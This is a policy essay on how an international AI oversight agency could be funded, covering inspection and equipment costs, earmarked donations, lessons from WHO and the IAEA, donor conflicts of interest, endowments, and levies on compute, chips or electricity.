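Hosts would have their own costs under any funding rule. If Belgium's estimate for nuclear inspections also held for data centres, host countries would spend at least another $20 million a year on escorts, records and preparation. Stopping the chips for an inspection could cost far more. If a site has 100,000 chips that each earn $2 an hour, a one-day stop would cost its owner $4.8 million. A stop like this on all 200 visits would cost $960 million, nearly twice the example agency's budget.

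The treaty needs to define which interruptions a host has to accept at its own expense. The IAEA's rule is a sensible starting point. Under it, hosts would pay for ordinary cooperation, and the agency would pay for special requests it had approved in advance. Inspectors would then have a reason to use methods that leave the chips running, or to visit during planned maintenance. But the agency would need a reserve fund for special requests, or a host could protect a suspicious site by making it too expensive to inspect.

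### Buying equipment that the host can't control

Inspectors need equipment to monitor a data centre between visits. Travel made up only a tenth of the IAEA's planned safeguards budget for 1991, while inspection equipment and the programme for technical support and development together made up almost a third. Data centres might need more equipment per site than nuclear facilities, because their operators can switch the chips to a different task in seconds.

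The host could contribute money but shouldn't buy or maintain these devices, since it would have many chances to alter them. The agency would choose the supplier, take delivery and hold the keys, and the host would provide space, electricity and a network connection. Nuclear inspections show why the treaty has to settle who pays even the small costs. According to Shea, states sometimes bill the IAEA for installing its equipment and sometimes don't.

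Shea proposes that companies exporting nuclear plants should supply the inspection equipment and include it in the sale price. The exporter and the plant's future operator would work out the design with the IAEA, and the exporter would remain responsible for the equipment for as long as the company helped maintain or run the plant. An AI treaty could put the same duty on chip makers. Chip buyers would then pay for the equipment, which would otherwise be a large purchase for the agency. But American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and China would have good reason to suspect a monitoring device from one of them. Equipment donated by another government would raise the same suspicion.

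Having the agency buy the equipment itself with members' dues would be safer. It could bring two identical devices to each site and let the host choose one at random to take apart and search for spying tools. The inspectors would then install and seal the other. Because neither side would know in advance which device the host would open, secretly altering either one would carry a high risk of discovery.

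If a device cost $1 million and lasted five years, two for each of the 50 sites would cost $100 million, or an average of $20 million a year, as much as all the visits. The example agency's $75 million a year for inspections and equipment could cover the visits and the devices, but not if it had to buy all the devices in the first year. Members would have to pay for them in advance or let the agency install them over several years.

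## Taking voluntary and earmarked money from governments

Members' dues may not cover all an AI agency needs, especially a large early purchase such as $100 million of monitoring devices. The usual solution is to ask a few willing governments for more, and they often want to choose what their money pays for. Earmarked money made up almost none of the resources of international development organizations in 1990 but more than half by 2020, as Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg found in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023).

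### How a gift enters the budget

A gift usually begins with a pledge, a promise of money that the agency can't spend yet. The donor and the agency then negotiate an agreement on the amount, purpose, payment dates and any conditions. The donor pays into a trust fund, an account that the agency keeps separate from members' dues. The agency reports on what it spent and achieved, and the donor decides whether to give again.

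A donor can steer the work at every stage. Staff who need a pledge may design a project around what they expect the donor to like. The agreement can then restrict how they carry it out. *Funding Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2021) reports that some governments have tried to stop WHO from using their gifts in countries they had sanctioned, and that others have required it to hire their nationals. Once work has begun, a donor can ask for extra reports and evaluations. The prospect of renewal may influence staff even if the donor asks for nothing.

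WHO's constitution allows it to accept gifts whose conditions are consistent with its objective and policies. Members have delegated that judgment to the director-general, and WHO's legal office screens the agreements. But Daugirdas points out that WHO had no formal list of conditions it must refuse. It published each donor's name and the amount but not the details of the earmarks, so outsiders couldn't check how well the screening worked. Donors can also make some demands informally, outside the agreement.

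### How WHO came to depend on gifts

When WHO began work in 1948, all its money came from dues. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told members in May 2026 that dues covered only 20 percent of the base budget by 2017, according to Premium Times' *WHO says finances stabilised after restructuring, funding shocks*. WHO (2025) puts dues at 16 percent of the approved programme budget for 2020–21, and Balkhy's *Open briefing introduction to WHA79* puts them at 12 percent of WHO's funding in 2021. The last figure is lower partly because it uses a different total, but by all three measures WHO depends on gifts for most of its work.

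Very little of that voluntary money was flexible. Around 2004 WHO created a category of core gifts that the director-general could spend wherever the budget had gaps. In 2016–17 this category made up only 4 percent of voluntary contributions.

Margaret Chan, a former WHO director-general, complained that voluntary contributions made WHO's priorities depend on what money was available and weakened members' oversight. From 2013, at her suggestion, members approved the whole budget instead of only the part that dues covered. They also capped the voluntary money that WHO could collect for each of its six categories of work. The caps could stop a popular programme from growing too large, but didn't require anyone to fund unpopular programmes.

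Members therefore gave the director-general more freedom to spend dues on programmes that attracted few gifts. This keeps those programmes going, but it also gives donors some influence over how the dues are spent. If donors pay for nearly all the work on one disease, the director-general has to spend the dues on the work they didn't fund.

Although WHO had already raised 85 percent of its base budget for 2026–27, its chief, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, blamed earmarking for "pockets of poverty" in emergency preparedness, drug-resistant infections, health financing, climate resilience and the social conditions that affect health, according to Anews' *WHO chief calls 2025 a year of stark contrasts* (2026). An AI agency could have a similar problem if donors paid for tests for cyberattack and biological weapons risks but not for translating standards, training inspectors or keeping records.

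A programme can also depend on a donor for much more than that donor's share of the total budget. Before the United States left WHO, it supplied nearly a fifth of the budget. But it paid for 34 percent of WHO's health emergency work, about half of its tuberculosis programmes and 75 percent of its work on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*.

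### Raising WHO's dues toward half of the core budget

In January 2021 WHO set up a working group of member states to find more reliable funding. Members adopted its recommendations in full in 2022, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO*. They agreed to raise dues gradually to 50 percent of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest.

Members have since approved two 20 percent increases in dues, one for 2024–25 and one for 2026–27. The second adds about $180 million over two years (Chakamba, 2025, *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*). This implies that dues now total about $1.08 billion for the two years, or 26 percent of the $4.2 billion base budget. The share is that high partly because WHO cut its planned budget from $5.3 billion, of which the same dues would have covered only 20 percent.

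The Center for Global Development, a think tank, gives a lower figure, saying dues have fallen to 17 percent. It also puts WHO's 2025 revenue at $3.1 billion, and 17 percent of that is $527 million, about half of the two-year total above. Both percentages can therefore be right if the lower one is dues as a share of all WHO's income, including money outside the base budget. WHO spent $3.4 billion that year and had to draw on its reserves.

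Dues would have to nearly double, to $2.1 billion, to cover half of a $4.2 billion budget. Tedros wants members to approve further increases in 2027, 2029 and 2031. Three more increases of 20 percent each would bring dues to $1.87 billion, or 44 percent of the current budget. The 2025 decision took effect the following year, so an increase approved in 2031 would probably come too late for the 2030–31 target.

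The increases in dues have still helped. Tedros said WHO would have been "in a far worse situation" without them, and by May 2026 he projected that it had funding for 90 percent of its base budget. But even if members approve every increase, WHO will have spent more than a decade reducing its dependence on voluntary contributions. An AI agency would do better to set high enough dues at the start than to plan on raising them later.

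### A milder case at the IAEA

The IAEA also takes voluntary money, but dues pay for most of its inspections. If donors gave less to its technical cooperation programme, the IAEA would have to cut or delay some projects, but inspectors could continue their routine visits.

The Technical Cooperation Fund works partly like dues. Members agree on a yearly target, and the IAEA uses its scale of assessment to suggest a share for each member. Members have no legal duty to pay their full share, but others can see when one pays less. The UN Environment Programme has tried a similar voluntary scale. Daugirdas reports that the scale at first brought in more unearmarked money from more donors but had become less successful by the time she wrote, so a suggested share is a poor substitute for a compulsory one.

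The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, which helps states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, is closer to the WHO's funding model because donors can earmark their contributions. Its current income and the earmarked share are unconfirmed. The EU has complained that nuclear security relies too heavily on money outside the regular budget, which suggests that members see relying on such money as a risk even in nuclear security.

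Curl recommends that an AI agency be able to perform its core functions even if it lost all its voluntary money. The IAEA comes closer to this than WHO does.

### Does earmarking change what agencies do?

People long associated the UN with compulsory payments, and Graham (2017) studies how its funding rules came to allow so much earmarked money. This change matters because it can move decisions away from the bodies where all members vote.

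According to E-International Relations' *How Well-meaning Donors Create the UN Machinery They Don't Like*, donors earmark money partly because nearly 200 states find it hard to agree on priorities. Frustrated donors fund what they want directly while keeping the core budget at zero growth. Heinzel and colleagues add that donors' goals grew further apart after the Cold War and that parliaments and auditors demanded more proof of results. Agencies also competed for money and were keen to accept whatever donors offered.

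Heinzel and colleagues studied whether earmarking affects the quality of an agency's work, using data on 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organizations approved between 1990 and 2020. They compared projects that had at least some earmarked money with those that had only core funding, adjusting for country, sector and year. On a scale from 1 to 6, World Bank evaluators rated the Bank's own performance 0.06 points lower on earmarked projects. Cost data for roughly 3,000 of the Bank's projects showed that supervising earmarked projects cost about 1.5 times as much. This is probably because staff spend more time reporting to donors and have less freedom to adapt the project.

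A simple comparison could be misleading, because donors may favour certain projects for political reasons, and those might go badly however they were funded. The researchers therefore also used the type of World Bank loan to predict which projects would have earmarked money, while adjusting for how well other projects performed. Trust funds support about 80 percent of traditional investment loans, for instance, but only about 35 percent of loans for policy reforms. Earmarked projects still did worse. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but it assumes that the type of loan doesn't affect performance in some other way that the researchers didn't adjust for.

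Earmarking has a very small effect on quality, and the effect did not appear in ratings of whether projects achieved their goals. It was statistically significant only for the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The Caribbean Development Bank had 14 projects in the data, too few to show much. The extra supervision cost is a better reason for an AI agency to be careful about earmarked money. If supervising a core-funded testing programme cost $4 million a year, earmarking could raise that to about $6 million.

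None of this shows whether donors can buy a favourable finding. The United States may have paid for most of WHO's HIV work because American officials already approved of it. Their money affected how much of that work WHO could do, but WHO might have given the same medical advice without it. To show that donors influence staff judgments, a researcher would need a case where staff changed a decision because of the money.

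Daugirdas describes how, in 2016, the UN listed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen among the parties to armed conflicts that commit grave violations against children. Saudi Arabia threatened to cut its funding for counterterrorism and humanitarian relief unless Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the coalition. Ban removed it, and then admitted publicly that he had considered the millions of other children who would suffer if UN programmes lost their funding. The threatened money did not pay for the list, so an AI agency that funded its inspections entirely from dues could still face pressure over a finding if the inspected government paid for the agency's training programme.

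Other examples are harder to interpret. Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80 percent of the budget of the UN's counterterrorism office, and critics said this made the office reluctant to address human rights violations. But the two governments may have funded the office because they already liked its approach. WHO doesn't name states when it publishes data on how well they follow its rules on disease outbreaks, and its dependence on voluntary contributions may be one reason. Such dependence doesn't always stop an organization from criticizing governments. The UN human rights office does so frequently, even though it received 63 percent of its 2019 budget from voluntary contributions.

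Curl mentions a suspicion that WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. The small size of those contributions weakens this explanation. They remained low in 2025, although China has since promised more. WHO may have had other reasons to avoid a dispute, such as needing China's cooperation to investigate the outbreak.

Donors do try to use this kind of influence. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) argues that far-right governments choose which programmes to fund in order to change how international organizations operate. It counts far-right parties in about a third of the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These governments' aims show why an agency needs protection, but they are weaker evidence that its staff would give in to pressure.

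### What earmarking makes possible

Governments would probably not give some of this money if they could not earmark it. Heinzel and colleagues find that core funding stayed largely stable while earmarked funding grew, so earmarked money mostly added to core funding instead of replacing it. They leave open whether core funding would have grown if donors could not earmark. If donors deliberately hold dues at zero growth and then fund their favourite projects, earmarked money partly substitutes for higher dues.

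Earmarked money is no more certain than core money to last in a bad year. Total contributions to development organizations fell from $107.6 billion in 2023 to $91.3 billion in 2024, and both core and earmarked money declined sharply, according to the OECD's *Funding to the multilateral development system*.

A better argument for voluntary money is that a few governments can pay for urgent work while the others are still negotiating, as some did when the IAEA began monitoring the Iran nuclear deal. An AI agency could use early contributions to recruit staff and develop tests before its first dues arrived. Daugirdas adds that voluntary money can make an organization less vulnerable when members withhold their dues.

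Earmarks also help governments explain the spending at home. A minister can show parliament which laboratory or training course the country paid for, but can't trace what its contribution to a shared budget bought. Politicians' personal experience can matter too. Mitch McConnell, an American senator who had polio as a child, supported WHO's campaign to eradicate the disease. A general appeal for WHO's running costs might not have moved him as much.

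The Lowy Institute's *The donor dependency trap in multilateral finance* argues that dependence on a few governments is a deeper problem than earmarking. Even if a large donor removed the earmark from its gift, it could still threaten to withhold the next one. But if the money comes from many donors and each earmarks its gift, the agency has many sets of conditions to follow.

### An offer of $60 million to test foreign models

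Suppose the example agency spends $150 million of its dues on testing each year. A government with a large AI industry offers another $60 million a year, but only for testing foreign companies' models. The testing budget would rise to $210 million, and the donor would supply 29 percent of it.

Daugirdas suggests that organizations might set a minimum number of donors for each project, cap any single donor's share and list the conditions they will refuse. She offers these as options because too little is known about current practice to draft detailed rules. Curl recommends similar safeguards for an AI organization, but would define which conditions are acceptable instead of which are prohibited. His version is stricter because it also rules out conditions that nobody thought to ban.

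A government could easily satisfy a three-donor minimum by asking two allies to contribute $100,000 each, and it would still control nearly all the money. The agency could require each donor to provide at least a fifth of the gift, but three allies could still give $20 million each to test their rivals' models. The rule protects the agency only if the donors want different things.

A cap would reduce the gift without changing its purpose. If no donor could supply more than 20 percent of the testing budget, the agency could accept $37.5 million, a fifth of the resulting $187.5 million total. But if the agency treated foreign testing as a separate project funded only by gifts, other donors would have to provide $240 million before it could accept the full $60 million. The treaty would therefore have to define what counts as a project. It should also cap each government's gifts to the whole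 agency, or a donor could spread its money over several projects and threaten to withdraw it all at once.

The list of acceptable restrictions is the rule that addresses the main problem, because it would let the donor choose a risk, such as cyberattacks, but not exempt its own companies. The agency might offer to spend the $60 million on testing every model above a certain level of capability, wherever the developer was based. Staff would still have to check for neutral wording that exempted the donor's companies anyway, such as a size threshold just above their models.

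The agency could also accept the original offer and rearrange its dues. If half the models came from the donor's companies, the agency would normally spend $75 million on each half. With the gift, it could spend $105 million on each half, using only dues for the donor's models and the $60 million gift plus $45 million of dues for the foreign ones. The restriction would then not affect the balance. But if the agency had only $30 million in dues for testing, it would have to spend at least twice as much on foreign models as on the donor's.

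But this solution looks bad even when it works. A foreign developer whose model failed a test would point out that a rival's government had paid for it. Daugirdas warns that the appearance of influence can make an organization's standards less trusted and less effective, even if the donor never affected a decision. The agency should therefore refuse the foreign-only condition and make the counteroffer. If the donor rejected it, the agency would still have its $150 million.

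If an agency refuses a gift, the donor might give the money to a less careful organization. Daugirdas notes that competition for gifts could lead organizations to weaken their rules, though it could also encourage them to strengthen their rules to improve their reputations. An AI agency would have an advantage here if governments and companies wanted its certificates because they trusted its independence.

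Even if the donor accepted the neutral terms, the agency would need to prepare for the end of the gift. Spending the money on additional test runs would be safer than hiring 200 permanent staff, because the runs would be easier to cancel. The agency should also publish the agreement. Daugirdas doubts that disclosure to member states alone would lead to much discussion or action.

### The proposed Global Fund for AI

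Voluntary money is better spent on helping poorer countries build and use AI. In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out a plan for a voluntary Global Fund for AI in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. The fund would start with commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries over two to four years.

The fund would begin with countries that have little computing power, few specialists and often no national AI strategy. It would pay for a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, so that these countries could try out uses of AI and take part in international negotiations. Under the plan, most recipients would probably be among the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. If all 92 shared the money equally, each would receive between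 $11 million and $33 million in total.

Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Pooling it would give each donor less control than funding a separate earmarked project. The fund would report its total spending without tracing each donor's contribution. Donors would sit on the steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of recipients, but independent experts would assess the proposals. Contributions and decisions would be public. The fund would close once it had met its goals, so it would not need donors indefinitely.

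Guterres called for the fund again at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, this time with a target of $3 billion, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site. Its account does not mention any pledges, and any made since then are unconfirmed. Even large pledges would not guarantee the money, since the UN's plan notes that several recent announcements of AI funding did not clearly identify where the money would come from.

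Making pledges legally binding can make them more reliable. Donors to Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, have signed such pledges for periods of 10 to 20 years. The World Bank issues bonds backed by these pledges. Investors pay for the bonds immediately, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The UN's plan suggests similar bonds for AI, including data centres.

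Binding pledges would protect recipients from a change of government in a donor country, but bonds repaid from those pledges are a risky way to buy AI chips. The chips may be obsolete long before the donors have finished paying for them, whereas a vaccine protects a child for years. Bonds would make more sense for buildings, power supplies and training, with yearly grants to replace the chips.

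## Taking money from foundations and AI companies

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve of reactor fuel. The investor Warren Buffett backed the offer financially. Most reactors run on low-enriched uranium, and a country that fears losing its supply may build its own enrichment plant, which could also produce material for weapons. A reserve would reduce the need for such a plant.

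### A gift with a matching condition

Under the terms in NTI's *International Fuel Bank*, the IAEA had to approve the reserve and its member states had to contribute another $100 million, or uranium of the same value, within two years. NTI left the reserve's structure, its location and the rules for using it to the IAEA and its members.

Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that NTI had to extend the deadline three times, by a year each time. A pledge from Kuwait completed the matching funds in March 2009. The IAEA's board approved the plan in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The agency then had to agree terms with Kazakhstan as the host country, arrange transit through China and Russia, and buy 90 tonnes of uranium, its largest single purchase up to then. The last shipment arrived in December 2019, 13 years after the offer, according to Jawerth in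 *Fully Stocked and Operational*.

After governments had matched the gift, the board still took almost two years to approve the plan. Some developing countries suspected that the bank was a way to make them give up enrichment. NTI had imagined the bank serving countries without enrichment plants, but under the plan put to the board, a country that used the bank would keep its right to build one. NTI still paid, which is good evidence that it had left the rules to the members.

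The United States gave $49 million, the European Union up to €25 million, and the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan smaller amounts. The IAEA expects the $150 million total to cover the uranium bank for at least 20 years without affecting the regular budget. The agency owns the uranium, and NTI has no further payment to withhold.

NTI chose the project, so it influenced what the board spent its time on. Buffett called creating the reserve "inherently a governmental responsibility", according to NTI's *Sam Nunn Applauds EU Contribution to IAEA Fuel Bank*. But governments had discussed such a reserve for decades without creating one.

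An AI agency could seek the same kind of gift for the $100 million of monitoring devices in the earlier example. A foundation might offer $33 million if governments provided the other $67 million, and the agency would choose the supplier and own the devices. But the devices would wear out, so members would have to agree at the start to pay for replacements.

### The Gates Foundation at WHO

The Gates Foundation gives to WHO year after year, so WHO always has future grants to consider. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London counted 640 of these grants, worth $5.5 billion, between 2000 and 2024, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*. The foundation supplied 9.5 percent of WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023. Swissinfo put its share at 13 percent in 2025, and the two figures probably differ because they cover different periods.

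Almost 60 percent of the $5.5 billion went to polio, 0.7 percent to strengthening health systems, and 0.2 percent to water and sanitation. In 2022 and 2023 the foundation provided 56.5 percent of WHO's money for polio eradication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*.

Critics think this gives the foundation too much power over WHO. Lawrence Gostin, a global health lawyer at Georgetown University, told Undark (2025) that because the foundation has so much money, it tends to set the agenda for much of WHO's work, which some people in the field consider undemocratic.

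The grant figures show what the foundation wanted to pay for, but not what WHO would have done without it. WHO's members made polio eradication a goal in 1988, 12 years before the Gates Foundation began, so the foundation can't have put polio on the agenda, though it may have kept the programme large. A better test would compare the grants with WHO's own flexible spending. The foundation changed the balance of WHO's work less than its grants suggest if WHO moved flexible money to neglected work as the polio grants grew, and more if WHO had to spend dues on supporting the polio programme.

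The foundation also has no vote in WHO's assembly, where each country has one. It told CIDRAP that governments should be WHO's main funders and leaders and that it hoped its own share would shrink. The researchers themselves put much of the blame on member states, which for four decades failed to raise dues in line with WHO's needs.

Governments can be worse donors than foundations. *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era* describes large contributors among WHO's member states opposing evidence-based policies, including guidelines on sugar and breast-milk substitutes. That opposition put pressure on WHO's advice itself, whereas the evidence against the Gates Foundation is mostly about which programmes grew.

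### WHO's rules for private donors

In May 2016, WHO's members adopted rules for its dealings with charities, companies, foundations and universities, in the World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016). An early WHO draft with the same title allowed only member states to make decisions in the governing bodies and required WHO to protect its standard-setting from undue influence. Members also asked for a register of the outside organizations that WHO deals with, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHA Gets First UN Framework Managing Non-State Actors* (2016).

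The strictest rules apply to tobacco and arms companies, which WHO refuses to deal with at all. The tobacco ban also covers lobbyists and lawyers who work for the industry, groups that it funds, and associations that have tobacco companies as members, according to a handbook passage in WHO's *Framework on engagement with non-State actors* (2018). WHO's *Tobacco/arms related disclosure statement* asks outside organizations about their investments over the previous four years, but they don't have to report general mutual funds whose holdings they can't choose.

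WHO is much less strict with other industries, promising only "particular caution" with companies whose policies or activities harm health and conflict with its standards. G2H2, a network of health campaigners, complains that the rules never define a conflict of interest beyond tobacco and arms. The Gates Foundation shows why that matters. *Corporate practices and health* cites research that found its endowment heavily invested in food and drug companies, with significant shares in McDonald's and Coca-Cola. Even without proof that these shares affected a grant, critics can point to how little the foundation gave to fight diseases linked to diet.

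Donors can also get around the rules. In 2020 WHO's leadership launched the WHO Foundation, a separate body that seeks money WHO is restricted from taking directly from companies and rich individuals, according to *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*. The study gave the foundation a B for transparency in its first reporting period and a D for 2022 and 2023, when it disclosed the source of less than half the money it received. ACORDS's summary of the study, which has the same title, adds that the gifts were fairly modest and followed donors' priorities instead of WHO's. An AI agency's rules should therefore cover any fundraising body that uses its name.

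An AI agency could not fully copy WHO's ban on dealing with the tobacco industry. WHO can write a guideline on smoking without help from cigarette makers, but a tester needs a developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. The agency could still refuse gifts from the developers it works with. It would need separate rules for fees. WHO, for example, exempts payments for services such as prequalification, its quality check on medicines, from its rules on outside donors.

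### Philanthropists first, or companies as members

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) asks one or more philanthropists to start an AI body without waiting for governments. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper. Deb worked for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, so he was partly addressing his own colleagues.

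They propose a gift in the tens of millions of dollars to employ 50 to 60 experts for three years. The experts would help governments write compatible AI laws, coordinate technical standards and support research in the public interest. The UN could then take over the institution. At the example agency's $250,000 per person per year, employing 55 experts for three years would cost about $41 million, so the estimate is reasonable for a body that mainly gives advice. The gift would leave little for testing frontier models. They also want the institution to build a global research computing resource, which would cost far more.

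Harris and Deb's main precedent is the $1 billion that the media owner Ted Turner promised the UN in 1997, while the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. Turner set up a separate foundation to channel the money, and UN officials oversee how the UN uses it. The gift helped the UN, but a donor who covers a government's unpaid dues makes it easier for that government not to pay. Harris and Deb concede that the UN should never have needed the help.

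Some of the urgency has passed, because the UN now has a scientific panel and a forum for AI, and WAICO has a founding agreement. Speed is still the best argument for private money. The paper says funders' power needs checks but leaves most of them to be designed. No offer of the money has been confirmed.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes making companies permanent contributors. Its paper *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a forum under the G20, a group of large economies, that would agree on standards for national regulators to apply. Companies whose AI exceeded a compute threshold would be full voting members, but states would have twice as many votes. States would also pay most of the budget, and companies would pay a smaller share, divided among them by market value.

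SCSP gives no exact split. If contributions were proportional to votes, the companies would pay $167 million of the example agency's budget. If the companies were worth $10 trillion together and divided this amount by market value, a company worth $3 trillion, mostly from advertising, would pay $50 million. A specialist developer worth $300 billion would pay $5 million, even if its models needed just as much testing. Market value is a good measure of what a company can afford, but it doesn't closely track how much work the company creates for the agency. Everyone would also have to agree on a valuation for developers without publicly traded shares.

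SCSP warns that the project would lose its legitimacy if people thought private funders had captured it. Its plan keeps companies in the minority but gives them votes on standards that will apply to them. Because the forum would have no treaty behind it, companies could probably stop paying. If they all did, the example agency would lose more money than it budgets for testing. A compulsory levy avoids that problem, but it needs legislation.

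### Company gifts and donors with shares

Companies already pay for some international work on AI. The ITU, the telecommunications agency that lets members choose their dues, runs a programme called AI for Good and accepts company sponsors for its summit. The current sponsors and amounts are unconfirmed. Sponsoring a conference is fairly harmless because running one doesn't involve judging anyone's products. But the ITU also sets technical standards, so the staff who sell sponsorships should not work on them.

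Companies pay for safety research too. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropists in creating an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The fund is useful to researchers but equals only 2 percent of the example agency's yearly budget. The model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to Britain's biosecurity initiative have a much higher nominal value. In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. It is unconfirmed how much of that has reached safety research.

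An inspectorate that took no company gifts would still be open to the industry's influence, because many AI safety donors own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer and a major donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which makes large grants for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation held about a quarter of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring. The current size of these holdings is unconfirmed.

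Suppose a donor gives the example agency $20 million a year and owns $2 billion of shares in a developer. If a bad test result cut the developer's value by 5 percent, the donor would lose $100 million, five times the yearly gift. The donor might never mention this to the agency, but the staff could work it out. The donor could also gain from a harsh finding about a competitor.

These donors may still be sincere. Some invested in AI companies partly because they were worried about the technology and hoped to influence its development, and they have funded researchers who criticize the industry. They are also among the few private donors with both the money and the interest to fund an agency, so one that refused everyone with a stake in AI might raise very little private money.

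WHO, which publishes a list of the medicines it considers essential, has accepted a similar risk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, has pledged WHO up to $58 million by 2028, according to Fierce Pharma's *After WHO loses its top donor in US, Novo Nordisk Foundation*.

### Blind funds, caps, disclosure and bans

Foundations usually deal with conflicts of interest by keeping the person who has one out of the decision. *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* describes a Gates Foundation policy under which an employee with a role at a potential grantee had to disclose it and stay out of decisions about the grant. Such a policy doesn't help when the conflict comes from shares the donor itself owns.

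In a blind pooled fund, donors would pay independent trustees, who would combine the gifts and pass them to the agency without names. This could work for a thousand small donations. But very few donors can give an AI agency $50 million, so the staff would probably guess who had, or the donor could tell them. Secrecy would also stop the public from checking for conflicts of interest, so an agency would do better to pool the money and publish the names. Pooling would still prevent a donor from choosing which tests to fund.

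Disclosure should therefore cover donors' investments as well as their gifts. WHO's form is a good model, but its exception for mutual funds may be too generous for AI. A foundation that invests only in a broad stock market fund could still own a lot of Microsoft and Alphabet stock. It has much less reason to favour one of them, though, so the agency could accept its money and ask roughly how much of their stock it holds. Disclosure is easy, but it doesn't remove the conflict and relies on someone else to object.

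Capping donations limits the damage if a donor leaves. If the example agency took no more than 5 percent of its income from all donors with large AI holdings combined, it could lose at most $25 million if they all stopped giving. The cap has to apply to the whole group because a fall in AI share prices could reduce all their gifts in the same year.

A ban on gifts is the easiest rule to explain and probably the best one to apply to AI developers. The agency would lose some money, but developers could still pay through a levy, which they could not cancel after a bad test result. A complete ban seems too strict for foundations and individuals who own shares in them. These donors could pay to train officials in poor countries, since they have little to gain from influencing that work. The agency should not let them fund inspections or tests through yearly grants.

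### What $2 billion would earn

An endowment is a gift that the agency invests, spending only part of its value each year. It suits a donor with a conflict of interest because, once the money has arrived, the donor has no later payment to threaten to withhold. The donor should have no right to take the money back or to appoint the people who manage it.

If the example agency spent 4 percent of a $2 billion endowment each year, it would have $80 million, or 16 percent of its budget. Britain's AISI spends about that much a year, so the income could keep a useful testing department running even if several large members stopped paying. The income could also replace almost three-quarters of the $110 million that the United States would owe on the UN scale. Covering the entire budget would take an endowment of $12.5 billion.

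The income could lose buying power over time. If investments earned 6 percent a year and prices rose 3 percent, spending 4 percent would slowly shrink the fund in real terms. After 20 years the yearly payment would buy only what $66 million buys today. Salaries for AI specialists could easily rise faster than other prices and make the loss worse.

A market crash would do more immediate harm. If the fund lost 30 percent of its value, the payment would fall from $80 million to $56 million. The agency could soften this by spending 4 percent of the fund's average value over three years, which would make the first payment after the crash $72 million.

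Members might also treat the endowment as a reason to pay less. If they cut their dues by $80 million, the agency would have a more independent source of income but no extra money for tests. The founders could prevent this by agreeing on the dues before accepting the gift, or the donors could make the gift conditional on what governments pay, as NTI did.

Someone who became rich from AI may want to give shares instead of cash. If the agency kept $2 billion of shares in a developer, a bad test result would reduce the agency's own income, giving it the same conflict of interest as the donor. It should accept such shares only if it can sell them immediately, which may be impossible when the company isn't publicly traded. In that case the donor would have to find a buyer first.

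## Levying compute or developers' revenue

Governments could make developers fund an AI agency through a levy, even if the agency refused gifts from them. The agency's founders would have to decide what the levy applies to, who collects it and how to set the rate.

### What to charge

Training compute is the levy base most closely tied to the risk. Developers already have a reason to count the operations in their large training runs, because some laws apply only above a compute threshold. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

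If all large training runs in a year used a total of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the agency would have to charge $10 million per 10²⁶ operations to raise $500 million. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million, so the levy would add 7 percent to the cost. If chips became twice as fast at the same rent, the same levy would add 14 percent. Members would have to revise the charge every year or two.

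The count is also hard to check. Only the developer and its cloud provider have the full records, and a developer could report one long run as several small ones. It could also use less compute for training and more for running the finished model on each problem, which would escape the levy. Developers would have to recover the levy later from customers or investors, since a model brings in no revenue while it is in training.

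Chips are easier to count, since the agency could use their makers' sales records. If the makers sold $300 billion of AI chips a year at $30,000 each, a levy of $50 per chip would be enough. The main risk is that makers would design chips that fall just outside the legal definition. After the United States restricted exports of fast chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions that it could still sell there. Buyers could also avoid the levy by ordering through countries outside the treaty. While chips are scarce, makers can charge about as much as buyers will pay, so they would probably absorb much of the levy. If supply caught up, buyers would bear more of it. A levy set as a percentage of the price, rather than as a fixed charge per chip, would not go out of date as chips got faster.

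A levy on data centres' electricity could use the meters that utilities already have. If AI data centres drew 30 gigawatts on average, funding the agency would take $1.90 per megawatt-hour, or 2 to 3 percent of an industrial price of $80. But electricity bills don't show whether a building's chips are training a model or streaming films, so operators of mixed sites would argue over the AI share. Operators that generate their own power would need sealed meters. Operators would pass the levy on to all their customers, including those who have nothing to do with frontier models. As chips became more efficient, the levy would also slowly raise less for the same amount of AI work.

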